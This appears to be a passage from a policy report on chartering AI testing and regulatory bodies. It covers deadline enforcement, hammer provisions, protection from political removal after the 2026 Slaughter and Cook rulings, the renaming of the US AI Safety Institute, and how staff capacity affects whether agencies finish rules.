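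The EPA and Interior also had the best records on statutory deadlines, meeting 64.5% and 63% of them. The EPA offices and the Fish and Wildlife Service together met about 85% of their judicial deadlines, so the gap between judicial and statutory compliance for these agencies is about 21 points, compared with about 32 points overall. Roughly a third of the apparent advantage of judicial deadlines therefore comes from which agencies had them.

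Agencies with little experience of court supervision also seem to do badly. The six offices in the table met 469 of 560 judicial deadlines, or 84%. The overall rate is below 80%, so the remaining agencies must have met no more than about a quarter of theirs, assuming that Atherley calculated both rates from the same records. This is weak evidence, because those agencies had fewer than 40 judicial deadlines between them, but a new AI body would resemble them more than it would the EPA.

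Another part of the gap comes from which duties reach court. Plaintiffs sue over clear duties where they expect to win, and many of these are repeated tasks, such as reviewing air standards or answering petitions to protect a species. The agency knows how to do these tasks and roughly how long they take. Congress's direct orders more often require the agency to do something new.

Judicial deadlines are also easier to meet because the agency helps choose them. When the EPA has plainly missed a mandatory deadline, the government is very unlikely to win in court, so often the only dispute is about the new date. Officials told Congress's audit office that they often settle such cases because settling is the most likely way to get enough time. The two sides can also agree to extend a judicial deadline, and if the agency meets the later date, a researcher who sees only the latest record may count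 a success.

Some of the effect is probably real, because a court that has approved a schedule can enforce it. In 1993, a union and the advocacy group Public Citizen petitioned the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to limit workers' exposure to hexavalent chromium, a toxic metal compound. OSHA started work on a rule but made little progress for nearly a decade, and a first lawsuit failed. A second lawsuit succeeded in 2002. The parties then agreed on a timetable, and OSHA met its deadlines of October 2004 for a proposal and February 2006 for a final rule.

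An AI body might get some of the same benefit if its Director negotiated a new date with the overseeing committee, since the Director would know how much work was left. The committee could not enforce that date as a court can.

### How deadline suits change an agency's priorities

GAO's *Environmental Litigation* (2014), a study by Congress's audit office, examined suits that accuse the EPA of missing a deadline. Nine of the 32 major rules the EPA issued between May 2008 and June 2013 followed seven settlements in such suits. The settlements came between ten months and more than 23 years after the statutory dates. Each set a schedule without deciding what a rule would contain, and five allowed the EPA to conclude that a rule was unnecessary.

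The effect on the agency's workload was clearest in its reviews of standards for toxic air pollutants, which are generally due every eight years. By October 2014, the EPA had completed 28 of these reviews, 27 of them after deadline suits. Another 57 were overdue. Most of the staff and money available for the reviews went to meeting a 2011 settlement that covered 27 overdue standards, but the agency still missed some of the settlement's deadlines and had to negotiate extensions.

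GAO concluded that the suits had only a limited effect on the EPA's priorities, because officials said the suits changed the timing and order of rules but not which rules the agency issued. That distinction means little for an agency that is always behind. If 57 reviews are overdue, whoever sets their order decides which pollutants the agency considers this year and which it leaves for the next decade.

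The main objection to deadline suits is that they give outside groups a say in an agency's priorities. Yeatman (2014) argues that the EPA has far more duties with deadlines than it can meet, and blames Congress for imposing them without enough money. Left alone, the agency could put its limited staff on the most important work. But anyone may sue over a missed deadline, so the national environmental groups that file nearly all the suits help decide what comes first. At a U.S. Senate hearing in 2015, Senator Mike Rounds similarly complained of a "sue-and-settle" process that overwhelms agencies.

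The burden on the agency can be heavy. In 2018, plaintiffs asked a court to order the EPA to complete nine rulemakings, when the court had already ordered it to complete 33 others by dates running to June 2020. The Fish and Wildlife Service even asked Congress to cap its spending on protecting species so that it could cite the cap as a defense.

The objection does not show that the agency would have made better choices alone. Congress had required all 28 of the EPA's air-toxics reviews, and the agency completed only one without being sued. Litigants could influence which duties came first only because so many were overdue. A charter that gives an AI regulator deadlines for three or four rules would leave litigants little to reorder. If it sets deadlines for 40, drafters should expect advocacy groups and companies to choose among them.

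The government may also have to pay a successful plaintiff's legal fees, either from a central Treasury fund or from the EPA's own budget, as GAO told Congress in 2015. One such payment could cost a small AI body a tester's salary, so its charter should direct these costs to the central fund.

### Hammer provisions

A hammer provision automatically brings a stated rule into force if an agency misses its deadline. Nobody has to sue, so standing is not an issue. Congress has rarely used hammers, but the evidence suggests they speed agencies up more than ordinary deadlines do.

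The best-known example is in the hazardous-waste amendments of 1984. Congress banned disposing of certain wastes on land unless the EPA determined within 32 months that the ban was unnecessary to protect health and the environment. It also banned injecting some wastes into deep wells if the agency had not regulated the practice within 45 months.

A hammer works mainly by changing whether the companies involved gain or lose from delay. Suppose, as an invented example, that a landfill operator expects an EPA rule to cost it $10 million a year and a complete ban to cost $50 million. Without the hammer, each year of delay saves the operator $10 million, so it has reason to contest every draft. Once the ban takes effect, each year without a rule costs it $40 million more than the rule would, so it has reason to help the agency finish. A company that burns waste would gain if the agency missed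 the deadline, because a ban on landfill would bring it customers.

Congress used a different default in the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990, which required new rules for food labels. If the FDA did not issue final rules within 24 months, its proposed rules would become final. Magill (1995), in *Congressional Control over Agency Rulemaking*, found that this default, known as a hammer, pressured the FDA to settle the main issues. It also strengthened the agency against food companies and opponents in the executive branch, presumably because blocking the final rules would only have brought the proposed ones into force.

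The FDA missed the deadline anyway, and its proposals became final on November 8, 1992. Fifty-nine days later, before any company had to comply with them, FDA's *Food Labeling Regulations Implementing the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990* (1993) revoked them and substituted rules that took account of more than 40,000 public comments. The FDA said that the hammer had fully achieved its purpose and that the new rules were a substantial improvement on the proposals.

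The agency was not a neutral judge, but the speed of the work supports its first claim. Its second claim shows the danger of this kind of default, because the inferior rules could have stayed in force if the FDA had been less diligent or had preferred its own drafts. Congress still used the device again in a 1992 law on dietary supplements. As that law's deadline approached, an FDA official said that the agency "fully intends" to publish its final rules on time, according to The Tan Sheet, a trade publication.

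Hammers have drawbacks even when they work. One case study cited by the Congressional Research Service found that officials neglected other duties, left decisions to more junior staff and arguably had too little time to resolve some scientific questions. Sylvester adds that a default must be unwelcome enough to make the agency act, but tolerable enough for Congress to accept if it takes effect.

This is a serious problem for AI, because legislators have to write the default years in advance. "No landfill disposal" was a blunt default, but everyone knew what it meant. A default such as "no model may score above 60% on a chemical weapons test" would depend on a test that might be obsolete before the deadline. A default has a better chance of lasting if it requires disclosure and leaves the technical details open. Congress could attach one to an 18-month deadline for an institute's first testing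 guidance:

> Within 18 months after this section takes effect, the Director shall publish final guidance on testing general-purpose AI models for their ability to help a person carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon. If the Director misses that date, no federal agency may sign a new contract for such a model until the Director publishes the guidance, unless the developer has published its own tests for these dangers, the results and their main uncertainties. The head of an agency may waive this rule for a single contract by publishing the reasons.

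The clause would give AI companies and the agencies that buy from them a reason to want the guidance on time. But it could backfire. The default would hardly affect large developers that already publish safety tests, while smaller rivals might lose federal business. The large companies would then gain from delay, and they could cause it by withholding the models and expertise that the institute needs. Some safety advocates might also prefer the default if they expected the guidance to be weak.

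The Director would face pressure to publish even thin guidance, because any final guidance would lift the restriction. Companies could meet the default with easy tests, and agencies could waive it routinely. A hammer of this kind would make sense only if Congress were content to leave the default in force for a year or two.

Congress can also withhold part of an agency's budget until it acts. A transportation spending law for 1988, for example, withheld a percentage of certain offices' budgets until the department issued a final rule. With this approach Congress does not need to write a default rule, but for a small institute it has the same flaw as any other budget cut. Closing a body that misses its deadlines would be harsher still, and would punish the public along with the managers.

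### Rewarding an agency that finishes on time

Wu proposes that Congress reward agencies for meeting deadlines, instead of penalizing delay, by promising lighter court review of rules issued on time. If an agency missed its deadline, courts would apply the usual test for an "arbitrary" or "capricious" rule. To lighten review, Congress could bar challenges to a rule's reasonableness, or let courts check only whether the agency had considered a short list of factors in the statute.

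The proposal is for an agency with a tight deadline and too few staff, which may be able to finish on time only by publishing a weaker rule and risking defeat in court. Wu argues that when speed matters most, Congress may prefer a weaker rule now to a better one later, and that only Congress can protect the agency if that rule is challenged. Courts do not seem to offer this protection on their own. Of the 103 federal appeals cases Wu found that mentioned both a statutory deadline and the usual test, only two suggested a court might be more lenient because the agency had hurried.

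Some courts let an agency skip public comments when its deadline is very short. They have accepted deadlines of 49 and 60 days, but not 12 months. Skipping comments is of limited help, because agencies use their answers to comments to show that a rule is reasonable. A rule issued without comments may come out sooner and then fail in court.

Wu acknowledges that agencies may make worse decisions without full review, and does not claim to show that trading it for timeliness is worthwhile in general. A well-staffed agency would have met the deadline anyway and might work less carefully under lighter review. The scheme may never suit an agency whose leaders strongly disagree with Congress, since they could meet the deadline with a rule that defeats the law's purpose and face little risk of losing in court. Nobody has tested the idea, because Congress has not tied lighter review to meeting a deadline.

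Lighter court review would be worth almost nothing as a reward to an AI testing institute, because companies rarely have grounds to challenge its guidance or reports. An AI regulator would value it more, since its first rules will probably attract lawsuits from well-funded companies. But the regulator's leaders may change with the next election, and the conflict with Congress that makes the scheme unsuitable could arise halfway through the work. If legislators tried the scheme, they could limit the lighter review to a first rule that expires after two years, and require the regulator to hold a full public comment period. The regulator would then have to defend the permanent rule under ordinary review, with two years of experience behind it.

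## Protecting the body from political control

Deadlines and penalties achieve little if a new administration can replace the officials bound by them. Insulation means the features of a body's charter that make it harder for elected politicians to steer the body or remove its leaders. American drafters used to rely mainly on laws that let the president dismiss an official only for stated reasons. In June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down that protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and its reasoning covers most agencies that regulate companies. A new US AI regulator will therefore need other forms of insulation.

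### The tools and how politicians get around them

| Tool | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | Stops a leader's tenure from following the election calendar | Does not prevent an earlier dismissal |
| For-cause removal protection | Limits dismissal to stated reasons, such as neglect of duty | Now invalid for most US regulators |
| Board with party balance | Divides power among several people and caps one party's seats | A president can leave the other party's seats empty |
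| Placement outside a ministry | Ends a minister's control over staff and publications | The body also loses the minister's support |
| Own lawyers and budget requests | Lets the body defend itself in court and tell legislators what it needs | Legislators can still refuse the money |
| Required qualifications | Rules out unqualified loyalists | Acting leaders may not need them |

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, had several of these features. Its five commissioners served staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three could belong to one party, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's summary, *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). The president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

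Staggered terms slow a president's takeover of an oversight body. With five seats and seven-year terms, a president fills on average 5 × 4/7, or about 2.9, seats in four years, so new appointees would become a majority only near the end of the presidential term. The change came faster in 2025 because former chairs usually resign their seats. President Trump named a new chair on his first day in office that January, and the old chair resigned a few weeks later.

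A fixed term without removal protection sets only the latest date on which a leader will leave office. In 1789 James Madison proposed this arrangement for the comptroller of the Treasury, who would serve for a set number of years "unless sooner removed by the President". Such a term still has some value because an early dismissal attracts attention.

Party-balance rules are also weak protection on their own. A cap limits how many members of the president's party may sit on a board, but it does not make the president nominate anyone from the other party. By law, no more than five members of the US Postal Service's board may come from the same party. *USPS nominations test the future of bipartisan boards* (Heckman and Wagner, 2026) reports that, as of July 2026, the Trump administration had nominated only Republicans. A president who can also dismiss the other party's members can leave a board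 with members from only one party.

A body inside a department, such as CAISI, depends on the secretary for staff, money and often permission to publish. Most US agencies also have to clear their budget requests, testimony and significant rules with the White House budget office, and the Justice Department represents them in court. Congress has exempted some agencies from some of these controls. In February 2025, however, President Trump's Executive Order 14215 required independent agencies to submit their significant rules for White House review and to follow the legal interpretations of the president and the attorney general. The order removed much of those agencies' practical freedom without changing any statute.

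Qualification requirements have a different loophole, which is the appointment of an acting head. After the failed response to Hurricane Katrina, Congress required the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to have experience in emergency management. In May 2025 the administration put David Richardson, who had no background in managing disasters, in charge as acting head.

### What the studies of insulation measured

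Most of the evidence on whether insulated agencies last comes from the political scientist David Lewis. In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), Lewis found that 62% of US agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by 1997, and that a change in the party in power raised the risk. In *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management in the United States* (2004), Lewis found that agencies insulated by features such as a location outside the departments, a governing board or fixed terms tended to survive longer than others.

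This is a reason to insulate a new AI body, but some of the extra survival probably comes from congressional support. Congress tends to insulate an agency when it cares about the agency's work and distrusts the president, and a Congress that cares will also defend the agency later. Not every termination is a political defeat, since an agency can also end because it has finished its job or another office has taken over its work. Survival also doesn't show that an agency performs well, since an insulated agency could do poor work for decades.

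In *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007), Lewis compared federal programs using the grades President George W. Bush's budget office gave them, from 0 to 100, for their purpose, planning, management and results. Programs whose bureau chief was a political appointee scored several points lower on average than programs under a career civil servant. The appointees had more education and more varied careers, but neither was related to the scores. The career chiefs had more experience in the bureau and stayed longer, and both of these were related to the scores.

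The graders worked for the president who had chosen the appointees, so any favoritism should have narrowed the gap in grades. But presidents may send appointees to programs that are already in trouble, which would widen it. Programs also earned higher grades for clear goals and good paperwork, and a testing institute could have both while missing a dangerous capability in a model. The finding on experience and length of service is the most useful to a drafter, because a charter can require experience and encourage long service.

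None of Lewis's three studies shows how much independence a particular charter gives. Selin's *What Makes an Agency Independent?* (2015) recorded 50 legal features of 321 US federal agencies. Selin then estimated each agency's independence with a statistical model, which assumes that an agency's underlying level of independence makes each feature more or less likely to appear in its statute. The estimates are based on which features occur together, so the features do not have to be weighted equally.

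Selin found that agencies' independence varies along two dimensions. The first is how far the law limits politicians' choice and removal of an agency's decision-makers. The second is how far it limits political review of the agency's decisions, such as White House clearance of its rules and budget. An agency can rank high on one and low on the other, which the usual division into "executive" and "independent" agencies hides. For a testing institute, freedom from review probably matters more, because the public needs to know that nobody has edited the results. But Selin measured the law as written, and a president who ignores a statute, or an order like the one of February 2025, can make an agency less independent than its score suggests.

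Hanretty and Koop compared agencies' legal and actual independence across countries in *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (2013). They treated an agency head's departure soon after a change of government as a sign of political control. Agencies with stronger legal protection were more independent by this measure, so the law seems to matter outside the United States. The measure cannot detect heads who keep their jobs by doing what ministers want, or heads whom ministers chose for their loyalty.

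Politicians seem to adapt to an agency's legal independence by appointing their allies. Ennser-Jedenastik (2016), in *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies*, studied 700 top appointments to more than 100 regulators in 16 West European countries. The more legal independence an agency had, the more likely a government was to appoint someone with ties to a governing party. Governments evidently take more care over whom they appoint when they can't dismiss them later. Protection from removal therefore needs to be paired with a check on appointments, such as required qualifications or confirmation by a legislature.

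None of these studies covers an AI body, and all of them use data from before 2025, when presidents generally respected removal protection.

### How Slaughter and Cook changed American law

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. Slaughter sued. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the FTC's removal protection was unconstitutional.

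The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a 1935 case that also concerned the FTC. President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed a commissioner over policy, and the justices unanimously ruled against him. They reasoned that the FTC's duties were partly legislative and partly judicial, so a commissioner used "no part of the executive power". Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that Congress created many agencies after that ruling, assuming they would have some independence from the White House.

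Chief Justice Roberts argued for the majority in 2026 that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, that officials who use this power therefore do so on the president's behalf, and that a president cannot answer to voters for the conduct of officials he cannot remove. The majority considered the FTC executive because it issues binding rules, decides cases against companies itself, and sues in federal court on behalf of the United States. More generally, an agency uses executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate against private parties.

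Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, pointed to some 140 years of practice, beginning with the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887, and predicted chaos. The decision dealt only with the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now fire members of dozens of similar commissions at will. The day after the decision, the Court declined to hear the appeal of a dismissed member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*. If Congress created an AI commission that could license models or fine developers, any removal protection for its members would almost certainly be invalid too.

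The Court decided *Trump v. Cook* on the same day as *Slaughter*. The president had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, over allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before she took office. By five votes to four, the Court let her stay in office while she challenged the dismissal. It upheld the law that protects governors from removal without cause during their 14-year terms. It also held that the president must give a governor notice and a chance to respond before removing them, though a written response may be enough.

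*Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), also by the Congressional Research Service, explains why the Federal Reserve kept a protection that the FTC lost. The First Congress set up a national bank whose directors answered to private stockholders, and a second, similar bank followed. The majority saw the Federal Reserve as the successor to these banks. Justice Barrett, who dissented, found a "serious tension" between the two rulings.

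Future cases may therefore depend on whether a body resembles a founding-era institution, and an AI regulator has no obvious predecessor from that period. Its supporters could argue that political interference harms safety testing as it harms monetary policy, but the majority relied on the history of the banks and did not adopt a general principle about expertise.

### Bodies that only test and advise

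*Slaughter* leaves Congress more room to protect a body that regulates nobody. The majority said that its rule need not cover an agency with no executive power. It also cited *Buckley v. Valeo*, a 1976 case that distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely help Congress legislate. Congress may create independent agencies to assist it with its own functions, but may not impose them on the president. An advisory body's protection thus depends on where Congress puts it as well as on what it does.

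The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board shows how exposed an oversight body inside the executive branch can be to political control. Congress created it on the recommendation of the 9/11 Commission. It analyzes how counterterrorism programs affect privacy and civil liberties, and advises the president and Congress. Its five members come from both parties and serve six-year terms after Senate confirmation. It cannot fine or sue anyone, and it does not decide cases.

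On January 21, 2025, a White House official emailed two Democratic members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, asking them to resign within two days, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). They refused, and the White House dismissed them. The chair, a third Democrat who had already planned to leave, went too, leaving one Republican. The board needs three members for a quorum, as the privacy group EPIC (2025) explained when it asked Congress to intervene.

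The Record reported that without a quorum the board could not open or close projects, although its staff could continue work that members had already approved. The board had also lacked a quorum for several earlier years, so empty seats were a known weakness of its design. LeBlanc told Just Security that the loss was likely to affect Congress's decision, due in 2026, on whether to renew a major surveillance law. It was also likely to affect European officials, who had relied on the board's independent reports when they accepted that American law adequately protects Europeans' personal data.

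LeBlanc and Felten sued, and the courts disagreed about the law that created the board, which sets members' terms but nowhere limits dismissal. In May 2025 a district judge inferred a limit from the board's design as a nonpartisan body of experts and ordered both members reinstated, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). On July 1 the D.C. Circuit suspended that order in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). The three judges said that Congress has to use "very clear and explicit language" to restrict the president's power of removal. Courts have occasionally inferred a restriction, but only for bodies that judge cases, and this board analyzes and advises.

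The two members have a reasonable answer. They told the appeals court that Congress had deleted an earlier provision under which members served at the president's "pleasure" and had given them staggered, fixed terms instead (MLex, *PCLOB members tell US appeals court Congress insulated board from presidential control*, 2025). It is hard to see why Congress would have deleted the provision if it meant to change nothing. In October 2025 the court put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter* (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025). The appeal was apparently still undecided in November 2026, because James (2026) was then urging the judges to side with the members in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*.

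Whatever the court decides, a law meant to give an advisory body removal protection should say so explicitly. Even explicit wording might not protect a body inside the executive branch, because no court has settled whether testing and advising count as executive power.

The powers a testing institute accepts would determine which side of that line it falls on. An institute that tests models with their developers' consent and reports to Congress looks like the investigative body in *Buckley*. If Congress let it demand models from companies and fine those that refused, it would look like the FTC. CAISI falls somewhere between the two. It cannot compel anyone, but it signs agreements for the government and assesses foreign systems for the executive branch. Congress could separate the functions by having a department demand the models and another body test them, but the testers would then depend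 on the department to use its power.

### How the US AI Safety Institute changed direction

The US AI Safety Institute had almost none of the protections in the table. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after the change of president. In March 2025, Knight (2025) reported in *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias' From Powerful Models* that NIST had sent the institute's research partners a new agreement. In it, NIST dropped references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness, and asked for work on reducing ideological bias and on economic competitiveness.

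In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", though the standards had always been voluntary. The change, which Congress did not vote on, also gave the center the task of guarding against foreign regulation.

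The change was smaller than the announcement suggested. The center kept its voluntary agreements with developers and kept testing whether models could help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons. It mainly lost its work on fairness and the wider social effects of AI. Its head has changed again since then, and the official who led it when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in 2026 no longer leads it.

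Britain's institute, which is part of a government department, was redirected in a similar way. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The same ministers had been in office since the previous July, which shows that ministers can redirect an unprotected body whenever their priorities change, even without a change of party.

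Removal protection would probably not have preserved the American institute's original purpose. A protected director could have stayed, but the secretary controlled the budget, the staff and the name. A statutory list of the institute's tasks would have protected that purpose better, since only a public vote in Congress could have changed the list.

### The case for leaving politicians in charge

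The main argument against insulation is democratic, since voters choose a president and should know whom to blame when an agency acts badly. In *Slaughter* the majority added that insulating an agency from the president does not take it out of politics, because members of Congress gain the influence the president loses. It supported this with a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, one of the three dissenting justices in 2026.

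That argument is strongest for a regulator that can fine people. It is weaker for a testing institute, which imposes no penalties, though its reports can drive away a company's customers and it spends public money. Politicians would also keep a good deal of control over an insulated body, since they choose its leaders, write its duties and approve its budget. Most voters would never hear of a canceled model evaluation, so they are unlikely to punish a president for it.

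Insulated bodies may also be easier for industry to capture, a serious risk for AI bodies because they already depend heavily on AI companies. A minister can sometimes overrule an industry that has grown too close to its regulator, and an insulated body loses that check. But companies lobby ministers too. Business leaders reportedly took part in the 2026 contest over export controls on Anthropic's models, and political control gave the public no obvious protection from industry in that case.

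The objection to insulation most relevant to AI bodies is that a body that belongs to no minister has nobody to argue for its budget or insist that others read its reports. Britain's institute has no legal independence, but its place inside a ministry probably helped it obtain access and staff. A drafter who puts an institute outside every department should expect it to lack this backing. Even inside a department, though, the backing lasts only as long as ministers stay interested, as the American institute found.

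Gibson Dunn expects policy to become more volatile as presidents gain control over agencies that used to be independent. Frequent changes of direction disrupt testing more than most work, because an institute has to run comparable tests for years to tell whether models are becoming more dangerous. If new leaders drop a test, the institute can no longer use it to compare new models with earlier ones.

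The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Elected politicians have a good claim to decide what a public institute examines, but no comparable claim to decide what it finds. A charter can let the minister set the institute's priorities, provided the minister does so in public, and still protect its findings from political interference.

### What American drafters can still use

Congress still controls the procedures a body must follow. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules on how agencies carry out their functions. Congress can require Senate confirmation of leaders, a quorum for decisions, or a supermajority that gives the minority party a veto. Each requirement has a drawback. A quorum rule lets the Senate block a board by refusing to confirm members, but it also lets a president disable the board by dismissing members,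 as happened to the privacy board. A supermajority rule can leave a board unable to act.

The drafter of a testing institute's charter can reverse the effect of these rules by making publication the default and requiring a quorum and a supermajority to withhold a report. Vacant board seats would then not stop reports from coming out. The staff should have the authority to finish and publish required work even if the board has no members.

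Congress may also be able to protect an official below the top level from removal. The Supreme Court has allowed limits on the removal of some "inferior officers", the legal term for officials who work under a department head. The director of a center inside the Commerce Department would probably be an inferior officer. The Court earlier rejected two layers of protection, in which a protected board could remove its subordinates only for cause. The director would have only one layer, because the commerce secretary has no protection. *Slaughter* did not settle whether Congress can still protect such a director. Gillian Metzger, a law professor, told the ABA Journal that the ruling's language is broad enough to give the president direct control over nearly all federal employees.

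A drafter who accepts that risk could write the following section, which assumes that the Center remains in the Commerce Department:

> The Secretary shall appoint as Director, for a six-year term, a person with at least five years' experience in testing computer systems or in a related science. The Secretary may remove the Director only for neglect of duty, misconduct or incapacity, and shall send written reasons to the committees of Congress that oversee the Center at least 30 days before doing so. If the post is vacant, the Center's longest-serving senior scientist shall act as Director. The Secretary may set the Center's priorities by written instruction and shall publish each instruction within 10 days. No official outside the Center may change, delay or withhold a report that this Act requires. If a court strikes down part of this section, the rest remains in force.

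The sentence about vacancies closes the acting-leader loophole. The one about instructions lets an elected government steer the Center, but visibly. The ban on interfering with reports is more doubtful because a president might argue that it limits his control over his subordinates. A secretary could also get around it by cutting the testing budget or dismissing staff.

The final sentence follows the Court's practice in earlier cases, where it removed an unconstitutional protection and left the rest of the statute alone. The law firm Paul, Weiss points out, however, that *Slaughter* did not decide this question for the FTC. Congress could go further and provide that certain powers lapse if the protection is struck down. Justice Gorsuch, who joined the majority, wondered whether Congress would have given agencies so much authority if it had known that the president would control that authority.

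A duty to give notice and reasons before removing an official is easier to defend in court than a limit on removal, but it is easy to ignore. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice before removing an inspector general, an official who investigates waste and misconduct inside an agency. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving that notice. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful, but did not reinstate anyone because the president could give notice and dismiss them again.

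Congress can also move the body out of the executive branch by creating a testing unit inside the Government Accountability Office. The president cannot remove the office's head, who serves a 15-year term, so the unit could test models and report to Congress with strong protection from the White House. It could not enforce anything, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws. Intelligence agencies might also hesitate to share secrets with it, and a hostile Congress could still cut its funds.

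The boundary between the branches is in dispute. President Trump has tried to dismiss Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, which is part of the Library of Congress. The Supreme Court let her remain in office while she sued, without ruling on the merits. The administration has since argued that *Cook* does not entitle her to stay, according to Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*. A drafter should wait for the outcome of that case before assuming that placing an AI body in the Library would protect it. In mid-November 2026 an appeals court was also considering the removal of members of two obscure boards, according to Birle (2026), in *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*.

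Congress could also charter a private nonprofit. The *Slaughter* majority mentioned the Boy Scouts of America and Georgetown University as chartered bodies that plainly hold no executive power. A nonprofit testing laboratory could choose its own leaders and sign its own agreements with developers. Its influence would depend on the quality of its work, and it would probably need money from government contracts or AI companies, either of which would let the funder put pressure on it.

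### Protection outside the United States

Most other democracies can still protect regulators from dismissal. The EU's AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers independently, impartially and without bias, but leaves most of the detail to the member states. EU data protection law is much stricter. It requires the authorities that enforce it to be completely independent, and allows governments to dismiss only members who have committed serious misconduct or no longer meet the conditions of the job. The AI Act generally assigns supervision of AI systems used by police and border agencies to these data protection authorities or to others that meet similar conditions.

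The Commission's AI Office has much less protection of its own. It is part of the Commission's administration, so the Commission can reorganize it or replace its head without changing the Act. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, so a developer's home government cannot simply order the office to drop a case, though the commissioners can set its priorities.

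The UK Parliament could give the AI Security Institute a statute like the one for Ofcom, the communications regulator. Ministers may remove the non-executive members of Ofcom's board only on listed grounds, such as misbehavior or a conflict of interest. A later majority could repeal this protection, since British courts cannot strike down a statute for weakening a regulator.

EU law binds national parliaments, so it can protect an oversight body in a way that British law cannot. Hungary replaced its data protection office with a new authority at the start of 2012 and ended the commissioner's six-year term more than two years early. The European Commission sued, and in April 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had broken EU law. By then the commissioner had been out of office for more than two years, and the successor was well into a nine-year term.

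## Funding and staffing the body

A charter can protect a director from dismissal and still leave the body too small to do its work. Legislators usually impose duties in one law and provide money in another, and nothing forces the funding to match the duties. Among US agencies that write rules, having enough skilled and experienced staff seems to matter about as much as a legal command.

### Capacity compared with commands

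The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews significant rules for the White House, works for the president and so has a strong reason to hurry the rules a president wants. Bolton, Potter and Thrower (2016), in *Organizational Capacity, Regulatory Review, and the Limits of Political Control*, examined more than 22,000 rules that it had reviewed. Reviews took longer when the office was understaffed and overworked, and low capacity made it harder for presidents to speed up their priority rules. Weak orders are therefore unlikely to explain the delays.

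The office had 77 staff in 1981 and 45 in fiscal year 2014, according to the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center. Its capacity fell less than its staff did, because since 1993 it has reviewed only significant rules. *Beyond Structure and Process*, an archival history of the office, attributes its influence less to President Reagan's 1981 order than to a decade of earlier experiments and Reagan's continued investment in its staff and standing.

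Bednar (2025), in *Presidential Control and Administrative Capacity*, ran a broader test on 5,161 rules that 152 agencies proposed during the first terms of Presidents George W. Bush, Obama and Trump. Agencies finished 64% of them before the term ended. Bednar used personnel records to score each agency's capacity by the size, expertise and experience of its policymaking staff. The scores predate each president's term, so the result could not have come from presidents building up agencies to write rules they favored.

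Bednar's statistical model estimates how quickly agencies complete unfinished rules, allowing for differences in workload, independence and political leaning. An agency with capacity one standard deviation above average was 57% more likely to complete a given rule at any point in time, and an agency one standard deviation below average was 26% less likely. These figures are inconsistent, because equal steps up and down have reciprocal effects in a model of this kind. A rate 26% lower for the below-average agency implies a rate 35% higher for the above-average one (1 / 0.74 = 1.35). The 57% may be the model's raw coefficient, 0.57, read as a percentage, so 35% is the safer figure.

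The rates can be turned into rough shares of rules finished within a term. If the average agency leaves 36% unfinished, then

- a high-capacity agency finishes 1 − 0.36^1.35, or about 75%
- a low-capacity agency finishes 1 − 0.36^0.74, or about 53%.

The gap is 22 percentage points. At the Interior Department, mandatory wording raised the probability of a rule by 18.6 points in Yackee and Yackee's basic estimate. The effects are similar in size, so this evidence doesn't show that capacity explains more than mandates. The studies also cover different stages of rulemaking, since Yackee and Yackee start from the law, while Bednar's main test starts from a published proposal and measures whether agencies finish the rules they propose. Capacity matters at the start too, as Bednar found that high-capacity agencies under closer presidential control began more significant rules.

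Bednar also found that presidential control made no meaningful difference to whether a low-capacity agency finished a rule. Bednar did not measure statutory mandates, but if the same is true of orders from Congress, a strict charter would do little for a body short of money and staff. The pattern is clear when the data include independent commissions but disappears among executive agencies alone, the group CAISI belongs to.

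Lack of expertise can also make the work worse. The Environmental Protection Agency once had to correct a rule on burning hazardous waste because a faulty formula implied that a person could safely eat 4.4 pounds of the residue a day. An AI testing body without enough specialists could make similar errors, and fewer outsiders would be able to catch them.

### Duties without money

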